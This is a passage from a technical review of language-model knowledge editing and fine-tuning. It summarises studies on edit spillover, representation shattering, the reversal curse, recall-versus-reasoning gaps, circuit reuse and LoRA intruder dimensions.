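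They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this world, written as alternating entities and relations. They held back some relations and combinations of relations to see whether the model could infer them. The model recalled 93.7% to 99.4% of the trained facts, depending on the ring, and did about as well on held-back relations that followed from their opposites. It scored 79.3% to 93.5% on unseen combinations of two relations. Its representations also formed rings, with the entities in the right order, so the model had apparently learned the structure of the world as well as the separate facts.

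They then used ROME to change single facts. The size of a change is the number of steps around the ring between the old answer and the new one. To measure how far the representations moved, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Here D is the table of pairwise distances, and ‖·‖ measures a table's overall size, as in the formula for CKA. R is zero if no distance changes. The next table shows the results for a ring whose facts ROME was supposed to preserve.

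| Steps between old and new answer | Change in recall (percentage points) | Average R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Moving the answer by one step did little harm, but moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge. When Nishi and colleagues plotted the representations, the rings in the badly damaged models had lost their shape, an effect they call representation shattering. In separate edits meant to correct the model's mistakes, R explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

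R alone can't distinguish damage from orderly reorganisation, because it also rises if entities swap places and the ring stays whole. The plots and the lost accuracy show that the change was destructive.

Nishi and colleagues regard the effect of distance as strong evidence, though not proof, that the distortion causes the loss. A longer move could also cause both the distortion and the loss, because a larger ROME update affects other keys more, whatever shape the representations had. The extent of the damage is still surprising, because the earlier learning theory predicts interference mainly where old knowledge conflicts with the new fact. Editing one ring harmed the other two almost as much, although their orders are unrelated to the edited ring's order. This may be because all three rings contain the same entities.

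The months of the year also form a ring in large language models, so Nishi and colleagues used them to test Llama 3 8B. For example, they changed the model's completion of "January is followed eight months later by the month of" from the correct answer, September, to August, July or June, which are one, two or three steps away. For each distance they made 36 edits with MEMIT, covering every month, in successive batches of four. As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning test, gradually fell. They found similar results in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and early signs of the same effect in knowledge about countries and their cities, which forms a tree.

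These results support the idea outside the artificial world, but they don't show that one edit can severely damage a large model. They come from 36 edits to the same 12 months, and the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the two-layer network.

### Predicting which facts will move

If spillover depends on shared representations, it should be predictable before an edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this, called CLaRE, in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*. They run the model on a prompt for each of two facts and take the representation at the last token of the subject's name, from a layer around the middle of the network or earlier. The score is the cosine similarity of the two representations.

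Baser and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs of facts by editing one fact in each pair and measuring how much the model's output changed for the other. They used five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The score's rank correlation with the change in output was 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order. Its rank correlation with the change in the original answer's probability was 0.70 to 0.85. GradSim, an earlier method that compares the gradients of the two facts, reached only 0.39 to 0.69 and 0.31 to 0.60 on the same measures and took nearly three times as long.

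These correlations probably overstate how well the score would work on ordinary facts. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of output changes, which makes them easier to rank correctly than if most had similar effects. Their comparison of layers, which they say uses the same pairs, also gives lower values for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71, and they don't explain the difference.

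They then scored pairs from a collection of 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was linked to 1,257 others by scores above 0.7, and several facts about Audrey Hepburn had nearly as many links. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links connected facts about different people or things. A list of related subjects would therefore miss many of the facts that an edit could affect.

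Some of these links may reflect wording more than knowledge. The prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", so the representation at the name already includes the wording of the question. The collection uses only 212 prompt formats. The score predicts how much an answer will shift, but not whether the shift is damage or should follow from the edit.

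### Damage from many edits

A developer who keeps a model up to date will make many edits, and spillover from one can undo another. Huang and colleagues made 2,000 requested edits in sequence from the CounterFact dataset. In GPT-J, ROME's success rate on the edited facts was 56.7%. Hase and colleagues had measured 99% when they edited one fact at a time. In Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 edits from the ZsRE dataset, the success rate was 1.9% for ROME, 32.9% for MEMIT and 94.0% for AlphaEdit. The model received more than 2,000 changes because each request came with related facts.

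One likely reason for ROME's collapse is that it protects keys estimated from ordinary text but doesn't account for earlier edits. AlphaEdit includes the keys of previous edits, which is consistent with its much better result. Its edits still had side effects. After the 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 65.6% for AlphaEdit, compared with 76.6% for the method that plans related facts together.

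Zhong and colleagues found that performance on multi-step questions fell further as they edited more cases at once, up to 3,000. An editing method can therefore pass a test of single edits and still be unsuitable for maintaining a model.

### General and specific facts

An edit to a general fact should affect more of what the model knows than an edit to a detail. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KnowledgeSmith* with facts from biology, economics, history and physics at three levels of generality. In biology, for example, the definition of the DNA double helix is at the root level, its effect on molecular biology at the intermediate level, and the year of its discovery at the leaf level. They edited 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters with AlphaEdit and with an unlearning method adapted to teach replacement facts, using 1 to 10,000 examples.

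One study concludes that general facts are harder to update than details, and that editing tends to change too many related facts while unlearning changes too few. Unwanted changes to related facts accounted for 35% of failures on open-ended questions after editing and 15% after unlearning. Contradictions between the new fact and related knowledge accounted for 30% after editing and 12% after unlearning. Facts about history were the hardest to change.

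The evidence about levels is much weaker than these conclusions suggest. Luo, Zhou and colleagues write that edits to details can reach near-perfect accuracy, but their plot comparing the levels shows accuracies of about 20% to 24% at all three, below the 25% that guessing would give on their four-choice questions. They also contradict themselves about spread. In the introduction they describe it as worst for general facts, and in the results as worst for specific ones. It is therefore still unclear whether an edit's effects depend on its level.

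### Does an edit have a correct set of consequences?

All these tests assume that someone knows which facts should change, which Hase and colleagues (2024) dispute in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Research on editing borrows its goal from belief revision, the branch of philosophy that asks how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something new. By that standard, an edited model should remain logically consistent. But some edits have many consequences that nobody knows, and Hase and colleagues list this among twelve open problems.

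Nishi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an edit that makes Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, the NBA's most valuable player in 1998. Several histories fit this edit, so logic alone doesn't determine whether the model should still believe that Jordan's team reached the finals, or whether it should believe that Miller played for that team. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is ambiguous in the same way. The tower still opened in Paris in 1889 if engineers moved it to Rome last year, but not if Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome.

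The problem affects RippleEdits itself. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same when he is given a new sibling, but they also describe a rule that gives a person the new sibling's mother. Either outcome is possible, since the two might be half-siblings. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. A low score on false facts can therefore reflect both real failures and reasonable answers that the benchmark doesn't accept.

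The objection is weaker where the right answer doesn't depend on an imagined history. For example, Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are the same person in any version of events. One can also look up the consequences of real changes. On multi-step questions about such changes, Llama 3 8B scored only 1.0% after AlphaEdit edits and 8.4% after ROME edits.

Edits also damage facts that should stay the same, and the objection does not explain this away. A false edit in the ring world leaves some questions open, such as where the displaced neighbour should go. But when Nishi and colleagues corrected a fact that the model had learned wrongly, every other fact had a definite right answer, and recall still fell by about 22 percentage points on average.

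## Can a model reason with a fact it learned by fine-tuning?

In the CaKE tests, fine-tuning connected new facts to other knowledge better than direct edits did, as one might expect from a method that makes many small weight changes. But the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B still failed most multi-step questions about false facts. Some of these failures depend on the order or wording of the training text, and others on where in the network the model retrieves the fact.

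### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known failure is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the name before the description and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. When a question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly 50.0% of the time for name-first facts and 96.7% for description-first facts. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. Given a description, it didn't assign the right name a higher probability than a random name from the training set.

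Neither adding other facts in both orders nor using a larger dataset helped. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so they could make the inference. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. The celebrity result is only suggestive, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on.

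*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Every rose is a flower, for example, but not every flower is a rose. This problem doesn't arise for the invented celebrities, because each description was meant to fit only one person.

Later work traced much of the reversal curse to the training objective. A model trained to predict the next token in sentences that put a name before its description learns to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both ordinary text and the same text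 with the word order reversed, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

The reversal curse still affects ordinary next-token training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B had near 0% accuracy on reversed questions, although its training text included many other facts in both directions. They then tried masked training, in which the model learns to write out a full sentence after reading it with part blanked out. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on fictional celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words, but fell back to 0% when they never blanked out the item that the reversed question asks for.

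Even the models that passed may have learned a fact and its reverse as two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the representations for the two directions stayed far apart, and they found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse with a linear probe. But they read each representation just before the answer, which is a name in one direction and a description in the other, so some distance is expected. The two directions could also be linked nonlinearly. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims a remedy for models that predict text in the usual order.

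### Facts that no document states

Fine-tuned models can also infer facts that their training text never states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on documents that contained only indirect evidence of a hidden fact, such as distances from an unnamed city to known ones, which together identify the city as Paris. Across five kinds of task, the models could state the hidden fact and combine it with background knowledge without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the same evidence in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

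In a related finding that *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews, models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour.

These results are compatible with the reversal curse. A model that has identified the unnamed city can predict every further distance more accurately, so training favours weights that represent the city's identity. Training on name-first sentences does not similarly favour weights that let the model retrieve the name from the description. The masking experiment supports this explanation, since reversal worked only when training required the model to predict the missing item.

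### The gap between recall and use

In *Connecting the Dots*, the hidden fact helped the models predict their training text. When the training text states each fact separately, the model can predict it without combining them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with biomedical and academic facts from STaRK, a collection of knowledge bases. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 6% of questions about these facts.

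In the chaining task, the model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to connect these two new facts to name the drug that targets the genes expressed in the embryo. In the intersection task, the model learned that the protein ALB carries both acitretin and propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as a side effect of acitretin. It then had to name the protein that carries both drugs. The intersection task is easier because a model that remembers only one of the two facts about ALB can still answer "ALB".

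Dai and colleagues measured the gap between recall and use in two ways:

ΔA = A_mem − A_gen and ΔT = T_gen − T_mem

A_mem is the model's accuracy on the trained facts at the end of training, and A_gen is its accuracy on questions that require combining them. T_mem is the epoch at which the model first recalls the facts, and T_gen is the epoch from which it answers the combined question correctly ten times in a row.

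To measure the delay, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each question on the facts needed to answer it. With LoRA, Qwen-2.5-1.5B recalled the facts for a chaining question after 10.9 epochs on average and could combine them after 16.9, a lag of 6 epochs. But only a third of the runs gave the right combined answer at the end, and the 16.9 average includes only runs that succeeded, so the two averages cover partly different sets of runs. Training all the weights shortened the lag to 2.3 epochs and raised final accuracy to 59%.

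Training on 1,000 facts at once is closer to ordinary use. When trained this way on biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them but answered only 12.4% of the chaining questions, so ΔA was 87.2 percentage points. On academic facts, it scored 98.2% on recall and 6.8% on chaining. Larger models didn't reliably close the gap. Judged by chaining, most of these facts met the definition of isolated storage.

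### Moving a representation between layers

Dai and colleagues suspected that the model had the necessary information but in the wrong layers. They tested this with self-patching, a form of activation patching that needs only the failed question:

1. Find the tokens that name the starting entity, such as "embryo" in the question about the drug.
2. Run the question through the model and save the representation of those tokens at one layer, the source.
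3. Run the question again, replacing the representation of the same tokens at another layer, the target, with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish, and record whether it now gives the right answer.

They repeated this for every pair of source and target layers, producing a square map of the pairs that work. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same layer, so nothing changes. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B on biomedical facts.

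| Condition | Chaining | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Written reasoning | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Patching from an unrelated question | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| Self-patching | 50.4% | 95.6% |

The 50.4% is an upper bound. Dai and colleagues tried every pair of layers on each question and counted the question as recovered if any pair gave the right answer, which requires knowing the answer in advance. The control with unrelated questions copied only between matching layers, so in a 36-layer model such as Qwen-2.5-3B it had 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296. Part of self-patching's advantage may therefore come from having more attempts.

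Other tests make it less likely that chance explains the whole gain. In about 500 failed chaining runs, patching at the entity's name recovered 64.1% of the answers, compared with 13.6% at a random token. Taking the representation from a direct question about the first fact produced a similar map. In runs that eventually succeeded, some pair of layers often gave the right answer as soon as the model could recall the facts, well before it could combine them unaided. The successful pairs then spread towards the diagonal. In failed runs they never reached it, perhaps because the training error was already so small that the weights had almost stopped changing.

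The most useful source layers were near the beginning and end of the network, and the best targets were in the middle. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that multi-step reasoning doesn't read. However, copying a late representation into a middle layer also lets the model process it a second time. The gain may show that the model needs more steps of computation, not that it has stored the fact in the wrong place. Written reasoning also gives the model more steps, and it recovered much of the same loss on chaining. (Its low intersection score may partly reflect the scoring, which rejected any response without the label "Answer:".)

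Their proposed remedy, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = answer loss + λ · average over i of ‖mᵢ − dᵢ‖² / ‖dᵢ‖²

For each token *i* of the entity's name, mᵢ is its representation halfway through the network and dᵢ its representation three-quarters of the way through. Training treats dᵢ as fixed, so the extra term pulls the middle layer towards the deeper one, with a strength set by the constant λ. With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen-2.5-3B, while recall fell slightly, from 99.5% to 97.8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, chaining accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.7%. The method helped all four models tested, which didn't include Qwen-2.5-7B, but none exceeded 19% on chaining. So although patching can recover an answer, this method doesn't train models to find it reliably.

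### Two routes to a fine-tuned fact

Self-patching moves information around but doesn't show which fine-tuned weights retrieve it. Nief and colleagues addressed that question with dynamic weight grafting, which transplants fine-tuned weights into the original model and can switch between fine-tuned and original weights from token to token. For example, the model can process an actor's name with fine-tuned weights and the rest of the sentence with the original ones.

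Researchers found two routes by which a fine-tuned model retrieves a fact such as who co-starred with an actor. In the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add the fact to the representation of the actor's name, and the original weights can read it later. In the recall route, the original weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the fact at the last token, just before the answer. Using the fine-tuned weights only in these two places nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none of it. In some models and sentences, one route was enough.

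To locate the recall route more precisely, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse. They trained one model on co-star facts in a single order, so that it learned the task but not the reversed facts, and another on both orders. They then transplanted parts of the second model into the first. The parts that mattered most at the last token were the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the network and the matrices that write the results of attention into the residual stream. Recall also required attention weights trained for the task, but not necessarily on those particular facts.

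The recall route could explain some chaining failures. If the model retrieves the first fact only in its last layers, it has few layers left to use that fact in a second step. But Nief and colleagues tested only single-step questions, and they counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. The recall route was also much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so the explanation may not apply equally to all models.

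### When the wording of the question decides

A model that has learned a fact may still fail a single-step question about it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning from retrieval with two rounds of fine-tuning on invented countries and capitals. In the first round, one copy of Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on facts written only as statements like "The capital of A is B", while another copy trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and lines like "Capital of A: B". In the second round, both copies learned the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

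Both copies then completed the new statements almost perfectly. The researchers also tried a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither round had included. The copy trained only on statements gave the right capital 0.0% of the time, and the other copy 97.7%. The statements-only copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts. The first round still helped when it taught wrong capitals (63.9%) or currencies instead of capitals (90.0%), so the model had learned a way of answering that it could apply to other facts.

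Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the representation at the last token before the answer. Copying it from the statement prompt into the list prompt raised the first copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. A representation from a prompt about another country worked almost as well, so the answer wasn't coming from the copied representation. Much of the effect came from the last word or punctuation mark of the prompt.

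They also shifted this representation during training, while the model read the new statements, towards the representation that another form of request produces. They removed the shift after training and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to compute the shift. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% without any shift during training and 10.0% with a random one.

These experiments show that a model's failure on one question is poor evidence that it stored the fact in isolation, since it may be able to recall the same fact when the question ends differently. But they tested recall rather than reasoning. The dependence on form may also be weaker in other models, since Qwen-2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts after training on statements alone.

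### Rewriting the training text

A common remedy is to restate each fact in many ways, but the kind of variation matters. The 30 wordings in the reversal experiments all kept the same order, and the models still couldn't reverse the facts. Jang and colleagues compared adding extra statements with adding other forms of request, each for only 5% of the facts. For facts that appeared only as ordinary statements, accuracy on list prompts was 0.3% with the extra statements and 38.1% with the other forms.

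In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) compared training formats in larger models. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training, and it answered only 11% of the questions about them. They then trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, varying the format, the kind of fact and the number of facts while keeping the amount of text per fact about the same.

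Training on question-and-answer pairs worked best on most tests. Models trained this way were even better at filling in blanks in Wikipedia-style articles than models trained on such articles. Numbers were harder to learn than other details, and accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text grew in proportion. It made little difference whether the facts concerned real or fictional subjects, but Ou and colleagues found that models recalled invented facts about celebrities better than those about made-up people. The two studies differ in models, training and amount of data, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflicting results.

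Training on worked examples that used the facts gave the best scores on reasoning questions, but the scores were still fairly low, and the same training worked less well for direct questions. The reasoning questions weren't too hard for the model, because Zhao and colleagues kept only those it answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt contained the necessary information. However, many of the questions didn't mention the subject of the fact. One asked how many members of parliament a diplomat might realistically meet in four years, and the model was supposed to recall an invented commissioner who had met 107. Putting such a fact in the prompt also signals that it is relevant. The low scores may therefore reflect a failure to recall the fact rather than an inability to reason with it.

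### Practice on problems that need the fact

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on questions that require the new fact as a reasoning step. Suppose McDonald's has a new chief executive, Robert Sterling. Gemini 3 first writes a short story that explains the change. The model being trained then generates questions that combine the new fact with older knowledge, such as "What is the slogan of Sterling's company?" One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each token, usually without seeing the story.

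The table gives their results for Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning. The false facts come from MQuAKE, and the realistic ones describe changes such as a new official or company head, usually an invented person.

| Training | Recall of false facts | Multi-step, false facts | Multi-step, realistic facts | Several realistic new facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to reworded direct questions | 100% | 23.7% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
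| The same kind of questions, with a teacher | 99.8% | 36.0% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Problems that need the fact, with a teacher | 98.6% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

Practice problems made the largest difference for false facts. The second and third rows use the same teacher-student method, so the gain comes mainly from the practice problems. The model did about as well when Gao and colleagues rewrote the test questions in unfamiliar forms. Some memorisation is still possible, because a practice problem could happen to combine the same facts as a test question.

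For realistic facts, plain training on direct questions was enough for models to answer most multi-step questions, but not those that combined several new facts. Connecting a new fact to one learned in pretraining may be easier for a model than connecting two new facts. This could explain why the models did so badly on Dai and colleagues' chaining task, where both facts were new. But the studies also used different models and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

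Written reasoning had opposite effects on realistic and false facts. When the model had practiced with final answers only, reasoning in writing raised its accuracy on questions combining several realistic facts from 71.9% to 99.0%, but lowered its accuracy on multi-step questions about false facts from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one example, the model's reasoning included the false marriage it had learned, labelled it "fictional" and reverted to its old knowledge. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well raised accuracy on the false-fact questions to 83.0%. When the teacher saw only a bare fact without the story, its reasoning sometimes treated the fact as an instruction to follow for that question, and the student learned to do the same.

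Reasoning practice can also harm a model that doesn't know the facts involved. Dang and colleagues found that replacing the known facts in one reasoning task with unknown ones lowered average accuracy in all six groups of tests, including direct questions about other kinds of fact. Gao and colleagues used a teacher model that had the missing information in its prompt, and their edited models showed no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though they sometimes applied the new facts where they didn't belong.

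## Does fine-tuning reuse existing structures or build new ones?

Whether a model can use a fine-tuned fact in other tasks may depend on where training stores it. If training attaches the fact to a representation the model already uses for other tasks, the model should be able to use the fact in those tasks at once. If training builds a separate structure, the model can do well on the trained task but fail on others. It is hard to tell which has happened in a large language model because nobody knows exactly what structures the model had before fine-tuning.

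### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

The most direct test is Park's experiment with invented cities, in which the experimenter knows everything about the world the model is learning. Each city has a random ID, and the model never sees its coordinates. It learns only from answers to seven kinds of geometry question, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" for the distance between two cities. The others ask for an angle, a compass direction, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. After training on all seven, a six-layer transformer arranged its representations of the 5,075 real cities in a recognisable world map.

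Adding 100 cities in the ocean changes none of the old answers, so a model with a good map only has to find the right place for each new city. Park fine-tuned the model on 100,000 questions of one type that involved the new cities, mixed with a smaller number of the original questions to prevent forgetting. Park then tested the new cities in all seven types, and scored the numerical ones with

score = log(e_before / e_after) / log(e_before / e_real)

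Here e_before and e_after are the errors on the new cities before and after fine-tuning, and e_real is the original model's error on real cities. If fine-tuning cuts the error from 1,000 to 100, and the error on real cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

Fine-tuning on angles improved performance on every type of question. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the new cities only in distance questions, an example of isolated storage. Park also fine-tuned models on all 21 pairs of question types, expecting each to do as well on every test as the better of the two models trained on just one of those types. Models trained on pairs that included distance generally fell short, so the distance questions cancelled some of the benefit of the other type. The nearly tenfold difference in probe errors is between these models and those trained on pairs without distance.

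To check whether a location in the middle of an ocean is hard to represent, Park trained another model with the new cities present from the start. The probe located them as accurately as any other city. That model had also learned from distance questions, so those questions do not cause the same harm when the model learns all the cities and tasks together.

Park also trained separate models on one task each. The distance model arranged the cities least like the others, as measured by CKA. The more similar two tasks' arrangements were, the better fine-tuning on one task carried over to the other, though Park stresses that this is a correlation. Distance was the exception among the seven tasks, and the models were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training text acts like the distance questions. It also didn't test corrections, because the new cities didn't contradict anything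 the models had learned.

### Shared in use, separate in learning

The seven-task model used one map for every question, yet some training bypassed it. Park explains this by distinguishing the forward pass, in which the model computes an answer, from the backward pass, in which the training program calculates how to change each weight. The backward pass favours changes that reduce the current error fastest, whether or not other tasks use the result.

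This can happen in a toy model that stores each city's position twice, as two numbers *x* and *u* that are equal for every city it already knows. The model answers angle questions using the average, (x + u)/2, and distance questions using 0.1x + 0.9u. For these cities the two formulas give the same result, so the tasks seem to share one representation.

A new city at position 1 starts with both its numbers at 0. Gradient descent on the angle formula moves both numbers equally and stops at (1, 1), where distance questions also give the right position. Gradient descent on the distance formula moves *u* nine times as far as *x* and stops at about (0.12, 1.10). Distance questions then give the right position, but angle questions give 0.61, and the city is no longer on the line where *x* equals *u*.

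Park similarly suggests that distance training stores the new cities in "hidden spaces" that the other tasks don't use, though the experiment didn't identify any. The toy model is also too simple, because training it on both formulas together would force the city back onto the line, whereas Park's model still misplaced the new cities when it trained on distance and another task together.

### A thin layer over old abilities

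Before 2025, the main studies of this question concluded that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made the strongest claim, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often a given letter, almost always "a", appeared in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count "b". The fine-tuning strings always contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could count "a" as before and add one.

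The model took the shortcut and answered incorrectly when the pattern no longer held. When Jain and colleagues removed the 5 to 15 neurons that most hindered the old task, the model could count "a"s again but got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s. They call the added part a wrapper, a small local change on top of an ability that stays largely intact.

The researchers designed the data so that reuse was the easiest solution, so the experiment shows what fine-tuning does when a shortcut is available. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, the old ability survived almost unchanged. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate when the old ability was useful only as a shortcut.

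In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. With the most effective method, 12% of stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model pretrained without twists. The researchers then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 updates, the share was 44% to 56% for the models pretrained with twists and 31% for the model pretrained without them. After 300 updates, the shares were 69% to 81% and 44%, respectively. The wrapper learned in fine-tuning had therefore suppressed much of the ability without removing it.

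### A stronger version of an old circuit

Fine-tuning can also improve an ability it doesn't directly train. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. Given a text such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", the model has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got better at this after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

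The researchers found 72 attention heads in the original model that together did the task as well as the whole model. Some of these heads find the position of the right object in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object. The researchers tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads alone |
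|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original model's circuit accounted for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of the same number of attention heads scored at most 1%. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. Copying internal states from the fine-tuned models into the original model also improved it, mainly because the fine-tuned models carried better information about position.

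The case for reuse is weaker if one looks only at the improvement. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the original circuit's 72 heads alone account for 6 or 7 of those points. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the old circuit and added about a hundred heads to it.

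### What later comparisons add

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found that fine-tuning reuses existing structures but connects them in new ways or changes how much each contributes. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model of the same architecture, on commands written in PowerShell, a scripting language. Both models classify the commands through much the same internal pathway. In Foundation-Sec, however, fewer late attention heads account for most of the effect, and feed-forward blocks link particular words in a command to the decision to block it.

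*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed Pythia-1.4B through LoRA training on five mathematical tasks. On most tasks, a circuit with 5% of the model's connections reproduced over 80% of its performance before and throughout fine-tuning. But the researchers searched for a new circuit at each stage, so the consistently high scores don't mean the circuit stayed the same.

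Longer training can make an old circuit much less important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much the performance of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, dropped on a task when its circuit for that task was disabled. For a task that requires choosing the right name in a sentence, the drop was 50% to 70% through most of pretraining, but only 9% to 13% after further training on about 51 billion tokens of selected text. Either a new mechanism had replaced the old one, or other parts of the model could now do the same work.

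Circuits show which components do the work, but not which features they carry. An auxiliary network trained only on the original model is likely to miss new features, as in Friedman and Song's study of the relocated Eiffel Tower. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features from both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual measure of where a feature belongs:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

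The vectors d_base and d_ft are the feature's contributions to the representations of the original and fine-tuned models. R is near 1 for a feature found only in the original model, about 0.5 for a shared one, and near 0 for one that fine-tuning added. Because R compares only the vectors' lengths, a feature can count as shared even if its direction has changed.

### New directions in the weights

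The main evidence for new structure comes from the weights themselves. A matrix fine-tuned with LoRA has the form

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is the original matrix and B and A are the small added ones. The rank *r*, often between 8 and 256, limits how many independent directions the update can use, and α sets its scale. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, used singular value decomposition to compare matrices before and after training. Each term of the decomposition has the form σuvᵀ, with directions *u* and *v* and strength σ. They call a direction in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

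LoRA produced many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, in both Llama-2-7B and the smaller RoBERTa. Training all the weights produced almost none and instead adjusted the existing strong directions. Very high-rank LoRA behaved similarly to full training, and at rank 2,048 a Llama model trained on mathematics had no intruder dimensions among its strongest directions. The limited rank thus seems to be part of the cause, since it confines the update to a few directions.

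To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers multiplied the strength of the strongest one in each matrix by λ, where λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes it. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting from fine-tuning by 33.3%, measured as loss on pretraining text, while test accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased forgetting. So intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting, and the model needs little of their strength for the new task.

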